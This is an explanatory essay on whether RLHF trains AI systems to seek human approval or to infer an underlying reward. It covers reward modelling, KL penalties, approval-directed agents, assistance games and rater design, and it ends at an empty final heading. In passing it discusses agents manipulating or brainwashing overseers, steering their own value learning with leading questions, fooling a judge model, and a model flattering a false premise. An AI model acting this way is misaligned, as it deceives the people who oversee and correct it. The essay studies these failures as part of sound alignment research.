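# Whether RLHF Optimizes for Approval or Infers a Reward

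## How RLHF works and what is disputed about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work but nobody can write a formula for it, such as writing a fair summary, giving a helpful answer or making a simulated robot do a backflip. Raters compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains on the network's predictions rather than directly on the raters' choices. The method became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it.

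Researchers broadly agree on the procedure but not on how to describe it. Some say RLHF builds a system that aims for human approval. Others say approval is only evidence, and training is meant to infer quality from it. The difference matters most where raters make mistakes, because what they approve of then differs from what is good.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

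Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue a passage in a chosen style, and raters preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. In summarization, models trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

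In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also worked on summarization but supervised their raters more closely. Raters preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to the full range of instructions that OpenAI's customers sent in. Raters preferred the outputs of the smallest resulting model, the smallest InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT was trained with InstructGPT's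 methods, with slight differences in data collection.

### The pipeline, step by step

In a simplified hypothetical case, a user states a false belief and the model can give only two responses. Response A corrects the belief, and response B agrees with it.

Training starts from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and hired contractors to demonstrate the behaviour it wanted.

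In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability. In RLHF, the model is the policy and each action is a whole response, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before any reinforcement learning, called the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the invented case, the reference policy gives the correction A 70% of the time and the agreement B 30%.

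Next, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a rater says which is better. Raters compare responses instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. For most comparisons they paid for only one contractor's opinion, and where they measured agreement, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

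Suppose raters who see both A and B choose B, the agreeing response, 60% of the time. Two raters drawn at random would then make the same choice only 52% of the time, so this pair is more contested than InstructGPT's average pair.

Developers then use the choices to train a *reward model*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the environment provides, such as points in a game, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. No environment provides a score for a good answer, so developers train a network to do it. They take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$, and adjust it until the difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. (This method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952.) OpenAI's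 reward models predicted the contractor's choice about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for contractors whose judgments were not in the training data. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, so a good part of the remaining error is probably disagreement between people.

In the last step, the policy answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring answers more likely.

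Left to itself this process goes wrong, since the reward model has seen only the sort of text that earlier policies write, and its scores for very different text mean little. A policy that trains on the score alone can drift towards strange responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as overoptimization. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The standard measure of the distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

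$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To calculate the divergence, one works out how many times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference policy does, takes the logarithm, and averages over the policy's responses. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. In the invented case, a policy that gave A and B equally often would have a divergence of 0.09 from the reference policy, using natural logarithms. One that always corrected the user would have a divergence of 0.36, and one that always agreed would have a divergence of 1.20. Shifting towards responses that the reference policy seldom gives increases the divergence more than shifting towards those it already gives often.

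The whole objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term is the *KL penalty*, and the coefficient $\beta$, a positive number that the developers choose, sets its size: a small $\beta$ lets the policy chase the score and a large one holds it near its starting point. InstructGPT's objective had a further term that kept the model in practice on ordinary pretraining text, which has no bearing on the dispute.

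Stiennon and colleagues describe the penalty largely as a safeguard that stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and from straying beyond what the reward model has seen. Ziegler and colleagues had raters judge only the style of a passage, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In that experiment, part of what the designers wanted came from the reference policy rather than from the raters.

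### RLHF in 2026

RLHF was once nearly a synonym for everything developers do to a language model after pretraining, but it is now one part of that work. Lambert divides current practice into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (where RLHF dominates) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Much of the recent growth in computing power has gone to training with verifiable rewards, but developers often combine it with preference training. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Developers also use AI feedback, where a language model compares responses instead of a person. This changes whose approval the reward model predicts, but it doesn't settle whether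 training optimizes for approval or infers a reward.

### Inference first, maximization second

The puzzle comes from the connection between the reward model and the policy. Statisticians would recognise fitting the reward model as ordinary inference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) assume that every response to a prompt has an unobserved *latent reward* that measures its quality, and that raters' choices give noisy information about it. The reward model is an estimate of this latent reward. On this account, a rater who picks the worse response has made a measurement error.

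Policy training maximizes $J$, which increases with the score $r$, an estimate of the latent reward, but does not include the latent reward itself. Where the two differ, the policy that maximizes $J$ follows $r$.

Christiano and colleagues describe RLHF in both ways. They treat the reward function as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", which raters can be wrong about, and even allow a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. But they also propose to use human feedback "to define the task", and it is hard to see how raters could be wrong about a task that their own judgments define.

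This has led to three readings of RLHF. The *approval reading* is that RLHF trains a policy to produce what the reward model predicts raters will approve of, so approval is the goal. The *reward-inference reading* is that RLHF treats rater judgments as noisy evidence about a reward that exists apart from them. The *response-inference reading* is that training with a KL penalty turns a prior over responses (the reference policy) into a posterior over responses, with the reward taken as given.

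The best-known statement of the last of these is *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak says he contributed the paper's initial idea and a sketch of its central proof.

The two readings with "inference" in their names concern different unknowns. Reward inference is about working out how good each response is. Response inference takes those scores as given, whatever their source, and is about working out which response to give. A person could therefore accept response inference together with either of the other readings.

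If training made the agreeable response B more common, RLHF would have done its job under the approval reading. Under the reward-inference reading, the shift would be a mistake, assuming that a correction really is the better response. Someone who held only the response-inference reading would say that the policy had updated properly on the reward it received.

### Mathematics, intentions and trained models

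Part of the disagreement persists because people conflate questions that call for different evidence. Algebra can answer what $r$ estimates and which policy maximizes $J$, once the assumptions are stated. The evidence for what the designers meant the ratings to represent is what they wrote and how they ran their experiments. Finding out what a trained model comes to pursue requires empirical study of the network.

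The record on researchers' intentions is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired raters because they lacked the time to do all the comparisons themselves. They treated the raters like a measuring instrument, training them, monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers (77% of the time) and giving them regular feedback. They did this because Ziegler and colleagues had reported a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what their raters evaluated.

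Ouyang and colleagues were more guarded, writing that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values more broadly. Yet they had contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, explaining that these were what they really cared about. They therefore judged the result by a different standard from the one they used to fit the reward model. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) chose to describe reward models as targets for optimization, not as accurate representations of what people value.

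None of this determines what a trained model does. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered the theories of unnamed experts. They suspected that it did so because few of its training prompts contained false premises and it generalized badly to those that did. The answer also looks very much like response B, so raters rewarding agreement could explain it too. The researchers explained InstructGPT's habit of hedging on simple questions differently. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the contractors had favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model had picked this up. They tested neither explanation. If both are right, only the hedging came from what raters approved of, and nobody could have told that from the model's answers alone.

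## Approval as the definition of the goal and approval as evidence about it

In training, a rater's judgment can either define the goal or serve as evidence about it, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Both roles favour the same responses when raters judge well, so a test that distinguishes them has to use mistaken judgments.

### The mistaken, deceived or bribed rater

In the earlier example, a user has a false belief, response A corrects it, and response B agrees with it. A rater chooses B. The developers later learn that the rater shared the false belief, had been shown a forged source, or had been paid to choose B. Should the system now value B less?

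If approval defines the goal, it should not. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the value of a response $y$ is

$$V_{\text{def}}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[a(y)\big]$$

where $a(y)$ is the approval that the rater gives to $y$. The system may have to predict that approval, hence the average, but nothing in the formula refers to the rater's reasons. If approval is evidence, the value is

$$V_{\text{ev}}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(y) \mid j, m\big]$$

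where $r^*(y)$ is the latent reward, $j$ stands for the rater's judgments and $m$ for whatever the system knows about how the rater reached them. News of a bribe changes $m$, so the value of B can fall although the judgment itself is the same as before.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better response, and that raters normally pick the better one 80% of the time. If a rater chooses B, the probability that B is better rises to 80%. If someone paid the rater to choose B whatever its merits, the choice carries no information and the probability stays at 50%. If raters who have seen the forged source pick the worse response 70% of the time, a choice of B by one of them lowers the probability to 30%.

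A system that treats approval as evidence about its goal may do things it does not expect people to approve of. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that learns its values from what its owner calls friendly. Such an AI might do something it does not expect its owner to call friendly if the values it has learned support doing so.

The test has to hold the rating fixed, because a rater who discovered the forgery might withdraw the rating, and then even a system that aimed at approval would change course. Anyone who says that approval defines the goal must also say whether they mean the rater's click or the judgment the same rater would reach after an hour's thought. If the considered judgment defines the goal, the click is only evidence about it.

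### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano, later first author of the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots, described an agent whose goal is defined by human approval. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur played chess this way, it would choose moves that Hugh thinks are good and pass over a better move if Hugh could not see its point.

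Arthur can be uncertain about the ratings, and Christiano points out that this affects how Hugh should give them. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur does it. Arthur would take a detour if the ratings reflected the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and at least 0.995 for the detour. In both cases, Arthur is uncertain only about what Hugh will say, not about whether Hugh is right.

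Christiano gives three reasons for wanting an approval-directed agent, even though it can do no better than its overseer's judgment. First, the overseer only has to judge the next action, whereas judging outcomes directly would take an overseer wise enough to evaluate the whole future. Developers could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together. Second, he wants to avoid locking in mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may never correct it, but an approval-directed agent will repair its own design if the overseer approves of the repair. Third, he expects such agents to fail gently. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly too, whereas an agent pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

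The argument about gentle failure is weaker than the other two, as Christiano partly concedes. An agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. To prevent this, Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed as well. The agent would then not look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the search.

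A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), addresses the same weakness with a distinction it credits to Abram Demski. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's programme for building such agents.) One kind of agent scores a plan by the approval it will eventually produce, so a plan to brainwash the overseer scores well. Another kind scores a plan by what the overseer thinks of it now, and an overseer who has not been brainwashed will presumably reject that plan. The essay compares the second kind to a person who longs for the approval of someone whose honesty they admire, and so would not use a trick to win it.

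The essay does not claim to solve two remaining problems. First, no human could inspect the billions of plans that a capable agent would consider, so developers need a learned substitute for the human, and its judgments may differ from the real person's. An RLHF reward model is also a learned substitute, so it has the same problem. Second, the overseer can't assess a plan in terms they do not understand. Judging plans in advance protects the overseer's judgment from the agent, but it doesn't correct false beliefs the overseer already holds.

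### Inferring goals in order to win approval

Researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than approval. A goal plus a model of the world is often the simplest description of how someone acts, and data about human behaviour is plentiful while feedback on single decisions is hard to collect. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano answers that an approval-directed agent can infer goals too. If an agent had to win the approval of an alien overseer, a sensible strategy would be to watch the aliens, work out from their behaviour what they value (*inverse reinforcement learning*), and help them get it. The agent might later find a better strategy, but in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as this strategy would bring. It would need only enough feedback to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes the overseer wants.

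Another objection is that approval-directed decisions can never be better than the overseer's judgment. Christiano answers this one more tentatively. He suggests that the overseer could judge each action with the help of another approval-directed agent, and he is optimistic as long as the two together can evaluate the action.

Christiano gives two reasons not to simply build the goal-inferring agent. The first is that an inferred goal is only an approximation, and an approval-directed agent can depart from it when it predicts that users would object to the result. The second is that people who design inverse reinforcement learning algorithms already have some standard for judging one design better than another. Making approval the goal states that standard explicitly, so the agent can help improve the algorithm.

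A system can therefore infer a great deal about what people want and still treat approval as the definition of its goal, depending on the criterion it uses for its final choice. If an agent infers that a user wants the truth, but gives B because it predicts that the user would approve of B more, then approval defines its goal.

### Agents that learn what to value

Three years before Christiano's essay, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had made the goal the thing to be learned. His agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and it updates the distribution as it observes and acts. *Value learners & wireheading* summarizes the rule for choosing an action, which in simplified notation is

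$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and $U$ is a utility function. For each action, the agent considers every history that might follow, works out which utility functions that history would support, and averages the utilities accordingly. Human approval enters only as one of the observations in $h$.

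Much then depends on $P(U \mid h)$, the rule that turns observations into beliefs about value. Suppose the agent thinks its owner is equally likely to want an easy task or a hard one. The easy task is worth 10 if wanted, the hard one is worth 2 if wanted, and an unwanted task is worth nothing. If the agent asks plainly and gets an honest answer, it can expect 6. It could also ask a leading question, to which the owner says "easy" 90% of the time whatever the truth. If it takes every answer at face value, it expects 9.2 from the leading question and so prefers to ask it. If it instead knows that the answer doesn't depend on what the owner wants, it learns nothing from the leading question, expects 5 from doing the easy task anyway, and prefers to ask plainly.

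*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that have an incentive to steer their own value learning in this way. It sets out the conditions under which the problem arises and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In the example, both agents treat approval as evidence, but only one passes the test. Treating approval as evidence protects an agent against bad judgments only if the agent has a good model of how judgments come about.

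*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same idea to the reward function that a designer writes down. The robot assumes that the designer chose this function because it produced good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind, and infers which true rewards would have made that choice sensible. If the designer considered only grass and dirt, the written reward gives very little evidence about the true reward for lava. A cautious robot will therefore avoid lava even if the written reward does not penalize it, whereas an agent that took the written reward as the definition of its goal would have no reason to.

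### Assistance games

The *assistance game*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the fullest version of the view that approval is evidence about the goal. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the environment's state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^R$ and parameters $\theta$ that describe the human's goal. Only the human knows $\theta$. In a coding task, $\theta$ might be the set of tests that the program should pass.

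To choose an action, the assistant needs a prior over goals, $b(\theta)$, and a *human model*, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would take a given action in state $s$. When the human acts, the assistant updates by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

The assistant then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the goals it still considers possible. The total includes later steps, when the assistant will know more, so asking a question or pausing can be the best action. If the human knocks the top block off a wall the assistant is building, the assistant shifts its belief towards lower walls, because someone who wanted a tall wall would be unlikely to do that. It then removes the rest of the top row.

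In an assistance game, the reward does not include the human's approval, so the assistant gains nothing by tricking the human into approving. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the main advantages over RLHF, along with the incentive to ask clarifying questions. But how the assistant treats human mistakes depends on its model of the human, $\pi_H$. It will discount actions based on false beliefs if $\pi_H$ allows for such beliefs, but it will give a mistaken instruction full weight if $\pi_H$ assumes that people never err.

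For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes so much computation. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Their assistant, which can't see the plan, helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

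The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It did not help at all, and the best of several modified versions built only about 7% of the house. They suspected that the algorithm struggled because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on that guess at the same time, from a very noisy signal. Their method separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses those predictions to simulate possible futures. This assistant built 27% of the house. With its help, the simulated human placed or removed blocks 158 times, compared with 200 times when working alone, and more of the house was finished.

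For the study with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and chose one that combined imitation of recorded players with planning. Participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness. They rated an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections.

The study makes a good case that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before. It does not show that they beat RLHF, because the researchers did not train an RLHF assistant. They thought raters would struggle to judge single actions, more than half of which are usually just movements.

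Minecraft also makes treating the human's behaviour as evidence look easier than it is, because every house has a plan that settles what the human wants, and the training program has a copy of it. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting written task descriptions, having one model play the human, and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would treat the simulated human's behaviour as evidence of the goal, but the judge's verdict would define success. An assistant that fooled only the simulated human would get a low score, but if the judge were fooled, the assistant would get a high score and nothing in the training would correct it.

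### Is there a fact to learn?

Armstrong's short essay *Learning values, or defining them?* makes this point. Researchers often write as though they are offering a procedure $P$ for finding humans' true reward $R$. He thinks that in most cases they have only offered $P$, and $P$ defines what the system will count as human values.

Armstrong compares two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has checked, but there is an answer, and a thorough enough search could in principle find it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Officially Argentina did, but Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand. Everyone already knows the relevant facts, and they only have to choose what "won" should mean. Armstrong suspects that questions about human values are often more like the second.

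Armstrong argues that whether $P$ is an imperfect estimate of $R$ or just $P$ affects what researchers do when $P$ gives a bad result. Those who believe in $R$ try to make $P$ more rational or make it converge faster, while the others ask whether $P$ is a good definition of human values. He thinks that question is the better one to ask even if moral realists are right and a true $R$ exists, since nobody has yet defined $R$ well enough to tell whether a procedure is approaching it.

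This is a serious objection to the reward-inference reading, because a judgment can be discounted as mistaken only if there is something for it to be mistaken about. But the objection applies to some judgments much more than to others. Whether the user's belief is false doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, so a rater who chose B because of a forged source got it wrong, whatever one thinks about values. The choice between a blunt correction and a gentle one may be purely a matter of preference. If so, a rater who prefers the gentle one has made no error, and there is nothing to infer beyond what people prefer.

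### Whose approval counts

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes a similar distinction about the raters themselves. On the *extension* model, raters stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. On the *evidence* model, they supply independent information, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. On the *authority* model, their choices bind the designers because of who they are, namely a representative group to whom the designers have handed over the decision. Each of these calls for a different way of running the process:

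| Model | Choosing raters | Instructing them | Checking their work | Combining their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters | A single verdict is usually enough; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare raters with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
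| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages, since the spread of opinion is the thing to measure |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

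Coyne classifies InstructGPT under extension. Its researchers acknowledged that it was aligned partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions, answered the contractors' questions about hard cases, and screened applicants partly by how often their answers matched the researchers' own. He classifies Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant under evidence. Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not filter them by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

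The InstructGPT classification seems right. The Anthropic one is more debatable, because leaving raters free to decide what "harmful" means looks rather like giving them authority over it. But Anthropic chose its raters mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the model, which supports Coyne's view because that criterion makes sense for choosing expert witnesses but not representatives of the public.

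Coyne calls the extension and authority models inconsistent, since designers cannot treat raters as an independent authority while selecting them for agreement and overruling them when they disagree. Combining extension with evidence usually fails too, because raters cannot track both the designers' opinion and an independent standard where the two differ. He allows an exception when the designers want raters to track that standard. Authority and evidence combine best. For example, we accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because their members were picked at random.

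He finds small inconsistencies of this kind in both papers. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive, which is a question about the raters' own knowledge. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack, which made their judgments less independent. OpenAI also told contractors to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. One contractor might apply what they took to be company policy and another their own opinion, and the reward model would learn from a mixture of the two.

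On both the extension model and the authority model, someone's approval defines what counts as good, but the models differ on whose. Suppose again that a rater chooses B because the rater shares the user's false belief, while the designers would have chosen A. On the extension model, the designers overrule the rater, whose judgment was only evidence of theirs. If the designers had held the same false belief, B would have been the right answer. On the authority model, the rater's choice counts even though the designers disagree with it, provided that it is a reasonable view of the question. A bribe would presumably void the choice on this model too, but only because a bribed rater no longer represents anyone, not because the choice is likely to be wrong.

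The approval reading is incomplete until its defenders say whose approval they mean. If Coyne is right about InstructGPT, the approval that mattered came from OpenAI's researchers, but the reward model learned to predict the contractors' choices. Where the two groups disagreed, a policy that pleased the contractors would have missed its goal, even if that goal was approval.

Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate questions and running a different process for each, based on the model that suits it: extension for tone, evidence for whether a medication dose is correct, and authority for whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. A single comparison between two responses mixes these questions, because a rater may choose one for its tone or for its accuracy. Some of the papers he surveyed fit all three models, including the one that introduced direct preference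 optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. He attributes this largely to their taking the preference data for granted. Their equations need only a record of which response a rater chose.

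## What a comparison tells us: the Bradley-Terry model

RLHF turns that record into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model can rate sports teams from the results of their matches. Reward model training treats responses as the teams and a rater's choice between two responses as the result of a match. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had worked on a similar problem in 1927, when he showed how to measure a sensation, such as how heavy a weight feels, when people can say only which of two is stronger. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula from a general rule about how people choose.

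The latent reward enters the mathematics of RLHF here and nowhere else, so the reward-inference reading depends on what comparisons can establish about it.

### From choices to scores

Suppose each response has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another response is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

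$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The *logistic function* $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. We can also recover the difference in scores from the probability by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. In the running example, raters choose the agreeing response B over the correction A 60% of the time, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's score is higher than A's by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$.

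Developers fit the scores by *maximum likelihood*, which means looking for the scores that would have made the observed choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, they minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If 60 of 100 raters choose B, and $d$ is B's reward minus A's, the log-likelihood is $60\log\sigma(d) + 40\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its slope is $60 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so the best fit is again $d = 0.405$. The average loss at that point is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for giving each response a probability of 0.5, so even a perfect reward model can predict very little about individual choices when raters are this divided.

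Real datasets don't contain 100 judgments of each pair. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

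Reward models still work because they estimate all the scores together. In the simplest version, described by Liu and colleagues, the language model represents a prompt and response as a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 of them in one small model), and the score is a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The weights $\eta$ are fitted by logistic regression on the difference between the winner's numbers and the loser's. Every comparison adjusts the same weights, so judgments about other users' false beliefs help set the scores of A and B. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a neural network's score differences approach the true ones, assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward varies smoothly with $\phi$.

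### The zero point and the unit

Only differences between scores appear in the loss. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the model's predictions, and because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, a different number could be added for each prompt with no effect on them either. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good, and the comparisons give no reason to think that a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need to keep comparisons within a prompt, and argue that raters would judge more accurately across prompts because the gaps in quality would be larger. Such comparisons would also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, where the only arbitrary choice left is a single number added to every score in the dataset.

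The unit is arbitrary too, unless someone knows how reliable the raters are. Sun and colleagues represent reliability with a number, here $\kappa$, that multiplies the difference in latent reward:

$$P(\text{B} \succ \text{A}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\,r^*(\text{B}) - r^*(\text{A})\,]\big)$$

At $\kappa = 0$ raters guess, and as $\kappa$ grows their accuracy approaches 100%. A 60% vote for B determines only the product of $\kappa$ and the gap between the responses, which is 0.405. The raters could be reliable ($\kappa = 2$) and the gap about 0.2, or they could be unreliable ($\kappa = 0.5$) and the gap about 0.8. The standard loss sets $\kappa$ to 1 by convention. In one of the paper's worked examples, raters label 67% of pairs correctly. Doubling either their reliability or the spread of quality among the responses raises this to 78%.

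Economists call this a problem of *identification*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines it as whether data can distinguish the true model from rivals that predict the same observations. The reward-inference reading is compatible with an arbitrary zero and unit, since Celsius has both and thermometers still measure temperature. But unlike a degree, a unit of reward may vary in size. If raters are less reliable on medical questions than on questions of tone, the same gap in quality will produce a smaller gap in scores on the medical ones.

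### One reward model where the data allow many

Maximum likelihood gives B the same lead of 0.405 whether 6 raters out of 10 chose it or 600 out of 1,000. A Bayesian would not treat the two cases alike. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the full inference as

$$P(\phi \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\,P(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the comparisons and $P(\phi)$ for a prior. The result is a distribution over reward models. RLHF keeps only its peak, the *maximum a posteriori* estimate, and the various devices that stop a network from fitting its data too closely play the part of the prior.

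Some prior is necessary. If B wins the only comparison between A and B, the likelihood keeps rising as B's lead grows, so without a prior the best fit is an infinite lead. A modest penalty on large scores (half the square of each score) reduces the lead to about 0.67, which gives a 66% chance that the next rater also chooses B.

The discarded part of the posterior can matter a lot. Suppose every share of support for B was equally likely before the vote. If B wins 6 of 10 choices, there is still a 27% probability that most raters prefer A. If B wins 600 of 1,000, that probability is below one in a billion. The policy trains on a lead of 0.405 for B in both cases.

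A policy that only maximizes average reward, and will never learn more, needs only the mean of the posterior. With ten raters the mean lead is 0.37, so using the peak instead makes little difference. But a point estimate doesn't record which scores are guesses. A system would need that information to request more comparisons where they would help or, as in Bayesian reward models, to treat responses unlike those raters have judged with caution. The reward-inference reading therefore accurately describes how the reward model is fitted, but the policy receives only the resulting estimate, without its uncertainty.

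### Does a good fit show that a reward exists?

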